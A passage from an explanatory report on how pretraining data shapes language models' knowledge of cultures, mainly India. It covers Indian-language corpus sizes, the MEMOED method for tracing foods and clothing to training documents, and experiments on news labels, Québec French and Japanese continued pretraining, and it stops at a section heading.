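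Together, these studies suggest that Indians have put a lot of English text online, but far less than Americans. They do not show how much of the text *about* India was written by Indians. Measuring that would require applying both kinds of label to the same pages, which none of the studies did.

Developers also discard many web pages before training. Lucy and colleagues tested ten common quality and language filters. One widely used set of rules removed 30% of pages from Southern Asia and 26% from Northern Europe, a difference too small to explain much of the imbalance between cultures in the training data.

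### Text in Indian languages

Text in Indian languages is much scarcer than text about India. Vaidya and colleagues list ten Indian languages that together make up 0.47% of Common Crawl. In Takase and Honda's sample, Dutch alone made up 1.9%, with about 25 million speakers. The table gives the figures for six of the ten languages, along with the amount of text in Sangraha, a corpus that AI4Bharat released in 2024:

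| Language | Speakers in India (millions) | Share of Common Crawl | Collected text in Sangraha (billion tokens) | Machine-translated text in Sangraha (billion tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 528 | 0.197% | 25.0 | 9.6 |
| Bengali | 97 | 0.108% | 16.2 | 13.8 |
| Marathi | 83 | 0.024% | 3.5 | 10.8 |
| Telugu | 81 | 0.018% | 4.4 | 11.9 |
| Tamil | 69 | 0.044% | 5.5 | 11.9 |
| Gujarati | 55 | 0.011% | 4.2 | 12.9 |

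Some of the Bengali text comes from Bangladesh, so even these shares overstate how much comes from India. The shares have probably changed little since then. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an automatically generated summary of Common Crawl's statistics for a 2026 crawl, puts Gujarati at 0.013% of pages.

Developers can partly make up for a low share by using more of the text that exists. Indian languages make up 7.7% of mC4, a version of Common Crawl that Google prepared for multilingual models. But developers can't use text that nobody has written or digitized. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), by NVIDIA and AI4Bharat, compares two related web corpora. FineWeb has over 14 trillion words of English, while FineWeb2 has about 11 billion of Hindi, less than a thousandth as much. Better collection helps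 somewhat. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) presents a Hindi corpus of about 90 billion tokens, more than twice the Hindi text in Sangraha, although projects count tokens differently.

Sangraha has 251 billion tokens. *BhashaKritika* (2025) puts typical English corpora at 5 to 15 trillion, which is 20 to 60 times as many. Most of Sangraha was not originally written in an Indian language. *Indic LLM Suite* (Khan and Khapra, 2024) explains that the project machine-translated all of English Wikimedia, the family of sites that includes Wikipedia, into 14 Indian languages, then converted the translations into the Roman alphabet, which many Indians use for informal messages. These two versions account for 163 billion tokens. Another 13 billion are English, which leaves about 76 billion tokens of collected text in Indian languages.

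That remainder includes material that an ordinary web crawl would miss. Khan and Khapra describe extracting text from scanned books, parliamentary debates and textbooks, and transcribing 80,000 hours of Hindi videos. For smaller languages, though, there is far more translated text than collected text. Assamese has 0.3 billion tokens of collected text and 11.7 billion of translated text.

In October 2026, NVIDIA and AI4Bharat released a corpus of 2.8 trillion tokens in 22 Indian languages, about 11 times the size of Sangraha. Every document in it is translated from English. About 40% of the documents come from a collection of questions and answers that a model generated from web pages, and others cover mathematics and code. Such text can teach a model to write Odia or Marathi and to discuss science in those languages, but it adds no information about India beyond what was in the English documents.

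Token counts also exaggerate the amount of content in some languages. The programs that split text into tokens break unfamiliar scripts into smaller pieces, so the Manipuri part of the new corpus has 50 billion tokens but is a translation of only 6.6 billion tokens of English. The Hindi part has about a quarter more tokens than the English it was translated from.

### Smaller regions and local writers

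The regional errors that Indian readers found would be easier to explain if researchers knew how much training text covers each part of India. The Culture Funnel's labels don't show this because they usually give only a country, so a film review from Mumbai and an account of a Bodo wedding would both be labeled "India".

Token counts by language can partly substitute for counts by culture. Sangraha has 34.5 billion tokens of Hindi but only 7.4 million of Manipuri, 1.5 million of Bodo, 0.3 million of Santali and about 60,000 of Dogri. The Dogri text is shorter than most novels. *Stereotyped by Silence*, which Common Crawl also points to, studies how models erase languages of Northeast India that are nearly absent from web-scale training data.

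The measured shortage of text in these languages suggests, but doesn't prove, a shortage of text about the places where people speak them. Someone in Manipur may write about local life in English, and an English encyclopedia may describe a Santali festival.

The shortage of text by insiders is also partly an inference. The inference is fairly safe for small languages, since few outsiders write in Bodo or Assamese. The shortage is harder to judge in English, where India is a common subject and authors rarely state their connection to the place they describe. Any of these audits would count a Delhi journalist writing about a harvest festival in Nagaland as Indian, but readers in Nagaland might still find the article full of clichés.

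## Can a model's cultural details be traced to its training text?

Audits of a corpus show what a model could have learned about India, but not whether a particular detail in its output came from that text. To check this, researchers need a model whose complete training text is public and searchable. OLMo-7B, a small model that the Allen Institute for AI released in early 2024, is one of the few such models. Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) used it in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* to develop MEMOED, a method for tracing the foods and clothes a model names back to the documents that mention them.

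### How MEMOED links a dish to a country

Li and colleagues had the model finish sentences such as "My neighbor is Indian. At dinner, he probably likes to eat". They collected 300 completions about food and 300 about clothing for each of 110 cultures (all countries or territories). A larger model, Llama 3 70B, then extracted 2,370 different foods and 1,002 different kinds of clothing from the completions.

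The next step is to find the documents that tie an item to a culture. A page that mentions both biryani and India could be a list of every restaurant in London, so MEMOED compares how often the page mentions one culture with how often it mentions all the others:

log ratio = log₂ (mentions of this culture / mentions of all other cultures)

The log ratio is 0 when the two counts are equal, 1 when the culture has twice as many mentions as all the others together, and −1 when it has half as many. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) There are three possible outcomes:

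- If the log ratio is 0 or more, the document counts as long as the item and the culture appear within 2,048 tokens of each other, which is the most text OLMo-7B can take in at once.
- If it is between −1 and 0, the document counts only if the two appear within two sentences of each other.
- If it is below −1, the document does not count.

Suppose a recipe page for biryani mentions India six times, Pakistan twice and Bangladesh once. India's log ratio is log₂(6/3) = 1, so the page counts as a link between biryani and India. Pakistan's is log₂(2/7), or about −1.8, so the page does not count for Pakistan, even if it describes a recipe from Karachi. If the page also mentioned Pakistan six times, both countries would have a log ratio of log₂(6/7), or about −0.2, and the page would count for each country only if it mentioned that country close to the word "biryani".

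A culture's contribution score for an item is the share of all documents mentioning the item that count for that culture:

contribution score = documents linking the item to the culture / all documents mentioning the item

If 10,000 documents mention biryani and 3,000 of them count for India, India's contribution score for biryani is 0.3. MEMOED calculates this score for every culture for which the model named biryani, then converts the scores to z-scores, which give each culture's distance from the average in standard deviations. An item is "memorized" for a culture if the z-score is at least 2.6. Biryani passes this test for India, but roast turkey doesn't pass it for any culture. Z-scores are unreliable in very small groups, so when the model named an item for five cultures or fewer, the item counts as memorized for the culture with the highest contribution score, provided that score is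 above 1/110.

The cutoff is too high for some items to reach. In a group of seven, no z-score can exceed about 2.45, so an item that the model named for six or seven cultures can never count as memorized, however closely the documents tie it to one of them. This seems to matter little, because the main correlations barely changed when Li and colleagues lowered the cutoff to 2, which such items can reach.

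"Memorized" is a stronger word than the method justifies. Here it means only that the model named an item for a culture and that the training text links the two unusually closely. The researchers did not examine how the model stores or retrieves the item.

### Four kinds of association

Li and colleagues sort the model's answers into four kinds of association between an item and a culture. The figures in the table are for food:

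| Association | Meaning | Indian example | Share of distinct items | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized | The training text links the item closely to this culture | Biryani for an Indian neighbor | 46% | 4% |
| Diffuse | The model names the item for at least half of all cultures, and the text ties it to none | Chicken or rice | 4% | 79% |
| Cross-culture | The item is memorized for one culture but the model names it for another | Biryani for a Pakistani neighbor | Already counted as memorized | 11% |
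| Weak | The item is a vaguer version of a memorized item, or a combination of common ones | "Vegetable and rice", from biryani | 38% | 5% |

The remaining items are mostly inventions, typing errors and brand names.

To find weak associations, the researchers had a version of OLMo define each memorized item, then looked for the definition's words among the leftover items. In one clothing example, they trace "long top" to the Indian salwar. But a salwar is loose trousers, and the long top worn with it is a kameez. The model may have used "salwar" for the whole outfit or simply defined it wrongly. Because the method relies on the model's own definitions, it cannot distinguish a sensible generalization from a mistaken one.

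Some answers in the cross-culture category are correct. Biryani is a traditional dish in both Karachi and Hyderabad, so a model can rightly name it for a Pakistani neighbor. MEMOED is poorly suited to shared dishes because it looks for outliers. If two cultures had equally strong links to a dish and the others had none, neither could reach a z-score of 2.6 until the model had named the dish for about 16 cultures.

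People from the cultures broadly agreed with the method on clothing and less so on food. Li and colleagues asked 257 people living in the United States, each born in one of eight countries including India, whether an item came from their culture or was emblematic of it. Their answers matched MEMOED's "memorized" label with a score of 0.85 for clothing and 0.67 for food, where 1 is a perfect match. Some of the mismatches were reasonable, since the training text also links India to "western style bridal gown" and Japan to "business suit". A close link in the text shows that people write about the item and the country together, but the item may not be traditional there.

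### Many specific dishes, few specific answers

For food, nearly half of the distinct items are memorized, but only 4% of responses contain an item memorized for the culture in question. The figures differ because a list of distinct items counts "rice" once, even if the model generates it thousands of times.

There were 33,000 food responses (300 for each of 110 cultures). About 1,360 of them contained a dish memorized for the right culture. These responses covered roughly 1,100 dishes, so a typical memorized dish came up only about once. Another 98 common foods, such as chicken and rice, accounted for about 26,000 responses, an average of more than 260 each. The model can produce a long list of specific dishes if someone samples it enough times, but a person who asks once will probably get a common food. Clothing was even more lopsided, with memorized items making up 26% of the distinct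 items but under 1% of the responses.

A response was almost three times as likely to contain a dish memorized for another culture (11%) as one memorized for the right culture (4%).

India did much better than average. Almost 30% of the food responses about India contained a memorized dish, compared with 11.5% for China and none for Trinidad. Only Mexico ranked higher for food, at 42%. For clothing, India ranked first. These results fit with how often web text mentions India. Even so, more than 60% of the food responses about India were generic.

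Generic answers are not necessarily wrong, since people in most countries eat chicken and rice. The prompts also made generic answers more likely, because the model had to finish one short sentence about a neighbor's dinner, with nothing to suggest that the dish should be distinctive. The stories in *TALES* were far longer and came from much larger models, so the 4% figure is weak evidence of how often such models name something specific.

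### Do more documents mean more knowledge?

The more training documents mention a culture, the more items the model tends to have memorized for it. Li and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. The model had memorized at least one food for 97 of the 110 cultures, with an average of about 11 per culture, but at least one garment for only 45, with an average of about two.

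The United States is an exception. It is one of the most frequently mentioned countries, yet about 96% of its clothing responses were generic and only 3% contained a memorized item. This is probably because Americans wear jeans and T-shirts, as people do nearly everywhere. MEMOED cannot attribute an item to a country if the model produces it for every country, so it understates the model's knowledge of cultures whose products have spread around the world.

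Li and colleagues suggest that common items crowd out specific ones because they are so much more frequent. They measured the gap by dividing the count of each common item by the count of each memorized item and averaging the ratios. For clothing, almost all the averages were above 1,000. Averaging exaggerates the typical gap, because a few very rare items can dominate the result. If "shirt" appears a million times, one memorized garment 100,000 times and another 100 times, the ratios are 10 and 10,000, and their average is 5,005.

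The size of the gap correlated with the number of cultures for which the model named the common item (0.55 for clothing and 0.52 for food). But every common item is compared with the same list of memorized items, so ranking items by the gap is the same as ranking them by their own frequency. The correlation therefore shows that more common words tend to turn up for more cultures, which is consistent with "rice" displacing "biryani" but does not test whether it does.

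Models also name items from well-documented cultures when answering about other cultures. The more documents on food mentioned a culture, the more often the model named that culture's dishes for other cultures (a correlation of 0.72), and clothing showed a similar pattern (0.76). The model's responses about cultures with few such documents included more dishes from elsewhere (−0.52), but there was almost no such pattern for clothing (−0.10). The first pattern is partly automatic, because the more of a culture's dishes the model has memorized, the more it can name for other cultures.

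To see why borrowing happens, the researchers looked at documents that mention an item together with both cultures. Documents that mention biryani, India and Pakistan were mainly about recipes, restaurants and cooking, which suggests that the model generalized between two related cuisines. Other links look accidental. The model sometimes described a Salvadoran neighbor as wearing a kimono, and the documents that mention kimonos, Japan and El Salvador had keywords such as "martial", "dell" and "laptop".

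### Correlation and cause

The method itself produces some of the correlation between the number of documents that mention a culture and the number of its memorized items. An item counts as memorized only if the documents link it to a culture, and a culture that appears in more documents has more chances to be linked to an item. Even if the model named dishes at random, India would probably have more dishes counted as memorized than Andorra.

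A second model gave similar results but adds only modest support. Li and colleagues repeated part of the analysis on a later version of OLMo-7B and found correlations of 0.83 for food and 0.59 for clothing. Each figure comes from only ten cultures, which the researchers chose from those with the most and the fewest distinct items. Leaving out the middle of a range tends to make a correlation look stronger. The two models are also from the same family, and their training texts overlap heavily.

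An experiment on a simpler task gives stronger evidence of cause. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, trained very small models from scratch and asked them questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil is about 15 times the size of France, but the training corpus for a related model mentions France about three times as often. Early in training, the models tended to choose the country they had seen more often. Later they tended to choose by position in the question, and with enough examples of the task they learned to answer correctly.

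The researchers then changed the training text so that it mentioned every country about equally often. The early preference for frequent names became much weaker, and it nearly disappeared when they also balanced the practice examples. With ordinary, unbalanced text, the preference faded during training but never disappeared. Even late in training, the models were more accurate when the right answer was the more frequent name.

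Chan and colleagues also examined saved versions of OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters. For the earliest available version of the largest model, name frequency best predicted the answers in 15 of 18 task variants. These included eight of the nine variants that asked for the smaller or lower of two things, where the more frequent name is usually wrong.

This makes it more plausible that frequency alone can push a model towards the familiar answer. But the experiment used models with 163 million parameters, about a fortieth of the size of OLMo-7B, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot show cause in the larger models. Balancing the countries also changed the subject matter of the text, because it replaced pages on American politics with pages on other subjects. Comparing the areas of two countries is also a very different task from choosing a believable dinner. Nor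 does frequency determine every default. In Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, models preferred metric units although web text does not clearly favor them.

### When a frequent word is still hard

*On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (Naous and Xu, 2025) found that models do not do best on the most common names, so frequency is not the whole explanation. Naous and Xu compiled 58,086 Arab and Western names of people, places, dishes, drinks, sports clubs and places of worship, each in Arabic and English. In one test, they inserted a name into a real social media post and asked the model to pick it out.

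In Arabic posts, Llama 3.3 70B picked out 96% of Western place names but only 81% of Arab ones. In English translations of the same posts, both figures were 98% or higher, and the gap shrank to about one percentage point. A simple lack of text about Arab places would not explain why the gap nearly vanishes in English. In Arabic, the model also had a large gap for women's names but almost none for dishes.

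Accuracy was generally highest for names that appeared between about 1,000 and 100,000 times in the web corpus mC4. It was often lower for names that appeared fewer than ten times, as a shortage of text would predict, but it also fell for names that appeared more than a million times. Naous and Xu trace this second drop to three features of the language:

- Many Arabic names are also ordinary words. "Makloube" is a dish, but the same word means "flipped". Arabic has no capital letters to mark the difference, and a count of the word includes both uses.
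- Other languages share the script. The name of the Moroccan town of Ouazzane is spelled like the Farsi word for "weight", so a multilingual model has seen it many times in text that has nothing to do with Morocco.
- Models often represent a frequent word as a single token. The dish and the adjective then look identical when they enter the model. Accuracy was worst for names of this kind, and models with very large Arabic vocabularies did especially badly on them.

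Among the most frequent Arab place names, models with about 70 billion parameters scored barely 70% on names with several meanings and nearly 90% on the rest.

These results show that the frequency of a word can be a poor measure of how much a model has read about the thing it names. They do not show that the models lack knowledge of Arab culture, because the name was in the post and the models had to recognize it, not recall anything about it. Naous and Xu also had to use mC4 as a stand-in for the models' unpublished training text.

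The same causes probably affect Indian languages, although the study did not test any. Hindi, Marathi and Nepali are written in Devanagari, which has no capital letters. Many Hindi names are also ordinary words, such as Asha ("hope") and Kiran ("ray of light"). This problem affects MEMOED less because it counts only documents that also mention the culture and works mainly with English text.

### Wrong pairings and the regions of India

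A model can also learn the wrong origin for a dish that appears many times in its training text. In *What are Foundation Models Cooking in the Post-Soviet World?*, Lavrouk, Naous and colleagues (2025) asked Llama and Qwen models in Russian and Ukrainian which countries various dishes came from. They then searched mC4 for documents that mentioned each dish together with a country.

The models did better on dishes that appeared more often with the right country, but accuracy rose more steeply with the share of pairings that were correct than with the number of correct pairings. A dish that appears with its own country in 1,000 documents and with other countries in 9,000 may therefore be harder for the models than one that appears in only 100 documents, nearly always with its own country.

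The researchers read 400 wrong pairings in each of three languages. In Russian and Ukrainian, many came from errors in extracting text from web pages, which were not a major problem in English. The models also had more difficulty placing a dish when the Ukrainian text used its Russian and Ukrainian names about equally often. Both findings could matter for India, where people spell the same dish's name several ways in the Roman alphabet and the smaller languages have much less clean text.

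Wrong pairings would also help explain why Indian readers found so many real details in the wrong place, such as a rice dish from Karnataka in a story about Andhra Pradesh. Web pages often list "South Indian" dishes together, and such a page would link each dish to several states. This is a guess, because Li and colleagues counted only countries, so they would have treated a Karnataka dish in an Andhra story as simply Indian. Their method would also work with states if enough documents name them.

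How well models appear to know India depends on whether they are tested on the country as a whole or on its regions. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) found that models often knew more facts about India, China and Japan than about Germany or Spain, and GPT-4 answered nearly 80% of the questions about India correctly. These models could still know little about Manipur or Nagaland, because training text can include many documents about a country but very few about some of its regions.

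### Tracing values and reasoning

Dishes and clothes have names, which makes them easier to trace than a character's reasons for obeying her parents. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tried to trace something closer to such reasons. They gave OLMo 2 32B, a larger successor to OLMo-7B, moral dilemmas in six languages, including Hindi, and searched its training text for exact phrases from its answers.

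Only about 3% of the tokens in the English answers matched the retrieved text, and the share was similarly low in the other languages. Farid and colleagues conclude that the model generalizes from many sources and rarely copies. Their conclusion is plausible, but the search would also miss any passage the model paraphrased. Farid and colleagues note that a match does not prove that a document caused an answer.

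The pages that matched Hindi answers were mostly in Hindi and mostly South Asian in origin. The method makes that result almost inevitable, because an exact Hindi phrase will rarely appear in an English document. The result is therefore weak evidence that the model draws on Indian sources when it writes in Hindi. If the model had learned a moral argument from American websites and then expressed it in Hindi, the search could not have found the source.

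*StereoTales* (2026) compared the harmful associations that models produced in ten languages and found no clear relationship between the number of associations and the amount of training text in each language. Extra text may add both knowledge and prejudice, so the number of documents can help predict how many of a culture's dishes a model knows without predicting how it portrays the culture's people.

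## Does changing the pretraining data change what a model knows of a culture?

To show that training text causes a model's answers, researchers have to change the text, keep everything else the same and compare the resulting models. Every comparison requires training another model, so the best-controlled experiments use small models. For larger models, most of the evidence comes from comparing models that developers have already released.

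### Leaving out a continent

*MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) trained 35 models from scratch on English-language news from 18 countries, grouped into four continents. "Asia" consisted of India and seven other countries, including Pakistan, Sri Lanka and Singapore. Some models trained on news from one continent, some on three, and some on all four. The models had 0.5, 1 or 3 billion parameters. Each trained on 41.9 billion tokens, so leaving out a continent meant using more text from the others.

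The researchers then measured how well each model predicted articles it had not trained on. The usual measure is perplexity, which depends on the probability *p* that the model gives to each correct token in a text of *N* tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p)

A lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/10 would have a perplexity of 10, the same as guessing among ten equally likely tokens.

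Models trained on one continent's news had lower perplexity on that continent's articles than on articles from elsewhere. Leaving out any continent's news raised perplexity on that news and on a mixed sample from all four continents. This is good evidence that the training text caused the differences, because the models differed only in that text.

Leaving out American news did the least damage, probably because news from elsewhere resembles it. When Mukherjee and colleagues used a program to sort the test articles into four groups by content, most American and European articles fell into the same two groups, and about half of the African and Asian ones fell into a third. A model can apparently make up for missing text about one place with text about a similar place, which suggests that leaving out a culture does the most damage when the training data covers few similar cultures.

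Perplexity is an indirect measure of cultural knowledge. A model trained on text with the names of Indian ministers and the word "lakh" (100,000) will predict Indian news better, even if it can't answer a question about what a Tamil family cooks for the harvest festival. The model trained without Asian news also had no news from any of the eight countries, so its results cannot show the effect of removing Indian news alone.

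### Labeling where a text comes from

A model may be trained on the right fact for India and the right fact for the United States without learning which fact belongs to which country. To address this, Mukherjee and colleagues trained half of their main models on articles that each began with a label giving the article's web address, country and continent. They trained the other half on the same articles without labels.

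The test used 1,700 questions that do not name a country but whose answers depend on it. One question is which department publishes census figures. The answer is the Department of Census and Statistics in Sri Lanka and the Registrar General in India. The researchers asked each question twice, with a label for a different country each time. A model "switched" if it preferred the labeled country's answer both times.

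| Model size | Trained without labels | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 6.0% switched | 7.8% switched |
| 3 billion parameters | 21.4% switched | 24.1% switched |

The questions included the labels for all four models, so the gains of about two and three percentage points come from training. Both gains are small, and each depends on a single pair of training runs, so chance differences between runs could account for some of each. The much larger jump from 1 to 3 billion parameters reflects more than size, because only the prompt for the larger models included an instruction not to answer for a different country.

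Ordinary training may teach the same skill without labels. The researchers did not train Qwen 2.5 3B with labels, but it switched its answer on 25 percentage points more of the questions when the questions had labels. That increase matches the best *MAPLE* model's.

Labels did not make up for missing text, since models trained without a continent's news predicted that news worse whether or not they had labels. But labels take almost no extra work to add. The web address alone gave nearly all of the improvement in perplexity, and developers already have the address when they collect a page.

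These questions test public facts more than customs. They cover subjects such as politics, schools, sports and public holidays, for which news is a good source. Two of the tests described earlier provide some evidence on customs. The 3-billion-parameter model with labels scored 13.5 points higher on BLEnD's everyday questions and 5.1 points higher on NormAd's etiquette scenes than a model that had no labels in training or in the questions. Some of the gain may therefore come from the prompt.

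### The kind of text matters

*MAPLE* varied where the text came from but used only news. Khan, Khoury and Kosseim (2026), in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, varied the type of text instead. They gave several models continued pretraining on French from Québec, always with 30 million tokens, except in one run with twice as many. The test asked for the meaning of 4,633 Québec expressions, with ten options for each. These are the results for CroissantLLM, a French-English model with 1.35 billion parameters:

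| Text added | Score on Québec expressions | Perplexity on Québec text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 17.2 |
| Mix of all sources | 33.7 | 15.9 |
| Mix without Wikipedia | 33.8 | 16.3 |
| Mix without literature | 28.3 | 10.5 |
| Only informal text, mostly web forums | 28.2 | 23.2 |
| Twice as much text, half of it informal | 33.8 | 15.7 |

Nearly all the gain came from literature. Removing Wikipedia, the largest source, made no difference, and doubling the amount of text added only 0.1 points. Training on informal text alone lowered the score in eight of the nine models Khan and colleagues tested.

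The run without literature had by far the best perplexity and almost the worst score. A model can therefore get better at predicting a region's text without learning more of the region's expressions. *MAPLE*'s perplexity results likewise do not show what the models learned about each continent.

Literature won't be the best source for every kind of cultural knowledge. Idioms are common in novels and rare in encyclopedias, but a test of Québec's history might have favored Wikipedia. For India, a model may learn the names of regional dishes from one kind of text and how a niece addresses her aunt from another.

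*Rewriting History* (2025) reports similar experiments on individual facts. Adding documents relevant to a fact consistently helped models learn it, and removing them made learning less likely. However, models sometimes failed to learn a fact despite the additions or learned it despite the removals.

### Japanese text and knowledge of Japan

Japan has so many language models that researchers can compare them without training new ones. Saito, Mizuki and colleagues (2024), in *Why We Build Local Large Language Models*, gave 35 models 19 tests in Japanese and English. For each language, they calculated how much computing a model had spent on it:

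compute for a language = number of parameters × number of training tokens in that language

Models' scores in English and Japanese were closely correlated on mathematics, programming and academic subjects (0.91 to 0.98), so English text seems to teach skills that also work in Japanese. But scores on quizzes about Japanese history, geography and society, and on translation from English into Japanese, rose with the compute used to train on Japanese text and had little to do with the compute used on English text. Saito and colleagues used only models without instruction tuning, so differences in fine-tuning can't explain the result.

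Takase and Honda compared newer models to see whether continued pretraining is a cheaper way to acquire this knowledge than training from scratch. The table shows four models that developers adapted to Japanese, with scores on NIILC, a quiz based on Japanese Wikipedia. The token counts for the starting models are estimated from the mix of languages in their output.

| Adapted model | Starting model | Japanese tokens in starting model (billions) | Japanese tokens added (billions) | Quiz score before | Quiz score after |
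|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swallow 8B | Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 274 | 210 | 30.7 | 58.3 |
| ABEJA 32B | Qwen 2.5 32B, fine-tuned | 144 | 70 | 26.8 | 42.5 |
| ELYZA 32B | Qwen 2.5 32B, fine-tuned | 144 | 20 | 26.8 | 36.2 |
| Bakeneko 32B | Qwen 2.5 32B | 144 | 18 | 35.4 | 32.3 |

Swallow's score nearly doubled, while Bakeneko's fell slightly. Bakeneko also lost a little on a second test of Japanese culture and gained a little on a third.

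The gains for ABEJA and ELYZA look larger than they probably were, because both started from the version of Qwen that Qwen's developers had already fine-tuned, which scored lower on this quiz than the original (26.8 against 35.4). Compared with the original, ELYZA gained only 0.8 points and ABEJA 7.1. Measured this way, the three Qwen models rank in order of how much Japanese text their developers added.

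Japanese text can matter more than a model's size. Sarashina 2.2 3B, trained from scratch on about 2.3 trillion Japanese tokens, scored 52.0 on the quiz, while Qwen 2.5 32B, which has more than ten times as many parameters, scored 35.4. But Qwen scored slightly higher on multiple-choice questions about Japanese subjects (84.3 against 81.9), which suggests that a large general model may be able to choose the right answer from a list when it cannot produce that answer unaided.

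### Is continued pretraining a bargain?

Across all the models, Takase and Honda found that the average score on three tests of Japanese culture rose with the logarithm of Japanese compute:

score ≈ a + b × log₂(Japanese compute)

The constants *a* and *b* come from fitting a line to the models' results. Each time Japanese compute doubles, the score rises by *b* points. The fit has an R² of 0.57, so Japanese compute accounts for 57% of the variation in scores. The rest must come from other differences between the models, such as the quality of their text and their fine-tuning, or from errors in the estimated token counts.

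Models with continued pretraining followed roughly the same trend as those trained from scratch. Takase and Honda therefore conclude that continued pretraining has no cost advantage for cultural knowledge. The extra knowledge of Japan comes from the extra Japanese training, and continued pretraining looks cheaper because someone else has already paid to train the starting model.

Swallow may be an exception. Including the share from Llama, it used about half as much Japanese compute as Sarashina and a third as much as LLM-jp 3.1 13B, another model with a large amount of Japanese in its original training. Yet it averaged 69.8 on the three tests, compared with 67.4 for Sarashina and 67.1 for LLM-jp. Its developers may have used better text, or Llama's English training may have helped. One model is not enough to be sure, but good continued pretraining may do better than the line predicts. Developers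 who want a generally strong model have another reason to start from an existing one, because they would otherwise have to repeat its training in mathematics and programming.

Swallow's gain on the quiz did not extend to folklore. For *Do Large Language Models Know Folktales?*, Tsutsumi and Jinnai (2025) used GPT-4o to help write 809 multiple-choice questions about yokai, the supernatural creatures of Japanese folktales. Among 31 models, those with continued pretraining in Japanese tended to do best, and Tsutsumi and Jinnai conclude that this stage is probably key. But an early version of Swallow 8B scored 51.1%, only 1.5 points above the Llama model in the same comparison. With 809 questions, that difference could easily be chance. Further ordinary fine-tuning brought later versions to 53.8%, another small gain.

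The quiz and the folklore test differ in format and used different versions of Swallow, so their results do not contradict each other. Even so, a model can learn a lot about a country's history and public figures without learning much about its folktales.

All these comparisons are observational. Companies that train on more Japanese text may also filter it more carefully or use a tokenizer better suited to Japanese. The compute measure also multiplies the amount of text by model size, so the fitted line cannot show how much of a gain comes from the text alone.

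### What each further gain costs

Under a logarithmic law, equal gains become steadily more expensive. Suppose that a model has trained on 100 billion tokens in a language and that every doubling adds 5 points to its score:

| Total tokens (billions) | Gain over the starting score | Extra tokens for the latest 5 points (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5 points | 100 |
| 400 | 10 points | 200 |
| 800 | 15 points | 400 |
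| 1,600 | 20 points | 800 |

The fourth gain takes eight times as much added text as the first. The law also explains why training a well-trained model on a little more text may have no noticeable effect. Bakeneko's 18 billion tokens increased its Japanese text by an eighth, or about a sixth of a doubling. In this example, that would add less than one point, which other changes to the model could easily cancel out.

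For a language with very little text, the first doublings of its data should require little new text. Another 0.3 billion tokens would double the collected Assamese in Sangraha, if developers could find that much.

The Japanese results also may not apply to such small amounts of text, because the models behind the fitted line had trained on at least hundreds of billions of Japanese tokens. In the Québec experiment, changing the type of text made a difference, but doubling the amount from 30 to 60 million tokens made almost none.

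Developers can generate text when there is too little to collect. *NileChat* (2025) used a model to write texts in Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, giving it local news, Wikipedia articles, phrases from television shows, and character descriptions based on World Values Survey respondents. The project also collected 110,000 articles about Egypt's cultural heritage and 30,000 about Morocco's. This approach can add more local material to a corpus than translating English pages does, but the generated texts may repeat the clichés of the model that wrote them.

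### Adding text in Indian languages

For India, the closest match to the Japanese studies is an experiment by the Indian company Gnani.AI. In *In-Place Indic Tokenizer Expansion and Continual Pretraining of Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B*, Benki, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) trained an NVIDIA model with about 32 billion parameters on another 120 billion tokens, 45% of them in Indic languages and the rest in English. They tested it on MILU, a benchmark in Indian languages that emphasizes knowledge of India but also covers general subjects.

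| Language | MILU score before | MILU score after |
|---|---|---|
| Kannada | 32.8 | 47.2 |
| Tamil | 34.2 | 46.6 |
| Gujarati | 34.4 | 46.5 |
| Hindi | 53.1 | 51.4 |

The model improved most in languages where it started out weak. It declined slightly in Hindi, its strongest language at the start according to a companion report, *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026). Raising the share of Indic text to 60% did not improve the overall result.

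An improved ability to read Kannada and Tamil would explain this pattern at least as well as greater knowledge of India would. If the new text had mainly taught the model facts about India, its Hindi score should have risen too, unless those facts were specific to the southern states and Gujarat.

The company's full training run supports the same conclusion. After more than a trillion tokens of training, the model's average MILU score had risen by 12.9 points, from 40.6 to 53.5. But its score on science questions in Indian languages had risen by 13.0 points, and those questions have little to do with Indian culture. In English, its score fell by 3.4 points on MMLU, a common test of general knowledge, and by 9.4 on a harder version. Benki and colleagues also changed the tokenizer, and they acknowledge that they cannot separate its effect from that of the extra training.

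Asking the questions in English would help separate a model's knowledge of a culture from its ability to read the language. *BertaQA* (2024) does this for the Basque Country, a region of Spain and France. Continued pretraining in Basque substantially improved models' knowledge of Basque culture, even when the questions were in English. Better reading of Basque can't explain the gain on English questions, so the models must have learned something about the culture from the Basque text. The same test would work for Tamil or Assamese.

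Other experiments with Indian-language text leave the question about culture open:

- **Translated text.** In *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs*, NVIDIA and AI4Bharat compared training mixes in twelve Indian languages under uniform settings. Adding their translated corpus to natural Indic text gave better results on knowledge and reasoning than public corpora did. Since the new text came from English documents, the gain does not show what more text by Indians would do.
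- **Hindi alone or with English.** *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* reports that a small Hindi-only model clearly beat its bilingual successor on the Hindi part of Global PIQA, a test of everyday common sense with locally written questions. This suggests that English can crowd out local knowledge in a small model, but the two are successive versions and may differ in other ways.

*AfriqueLLM* (2026) uses 26 billion tokens for continued pretraining in 20 African languages. The data includes code, mathematics and translations of English sources. The translations are partly meant to preserve the model's existing general knowledge, so the mix is not designed to isolate the effect of local text.

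### Adding text about a culture

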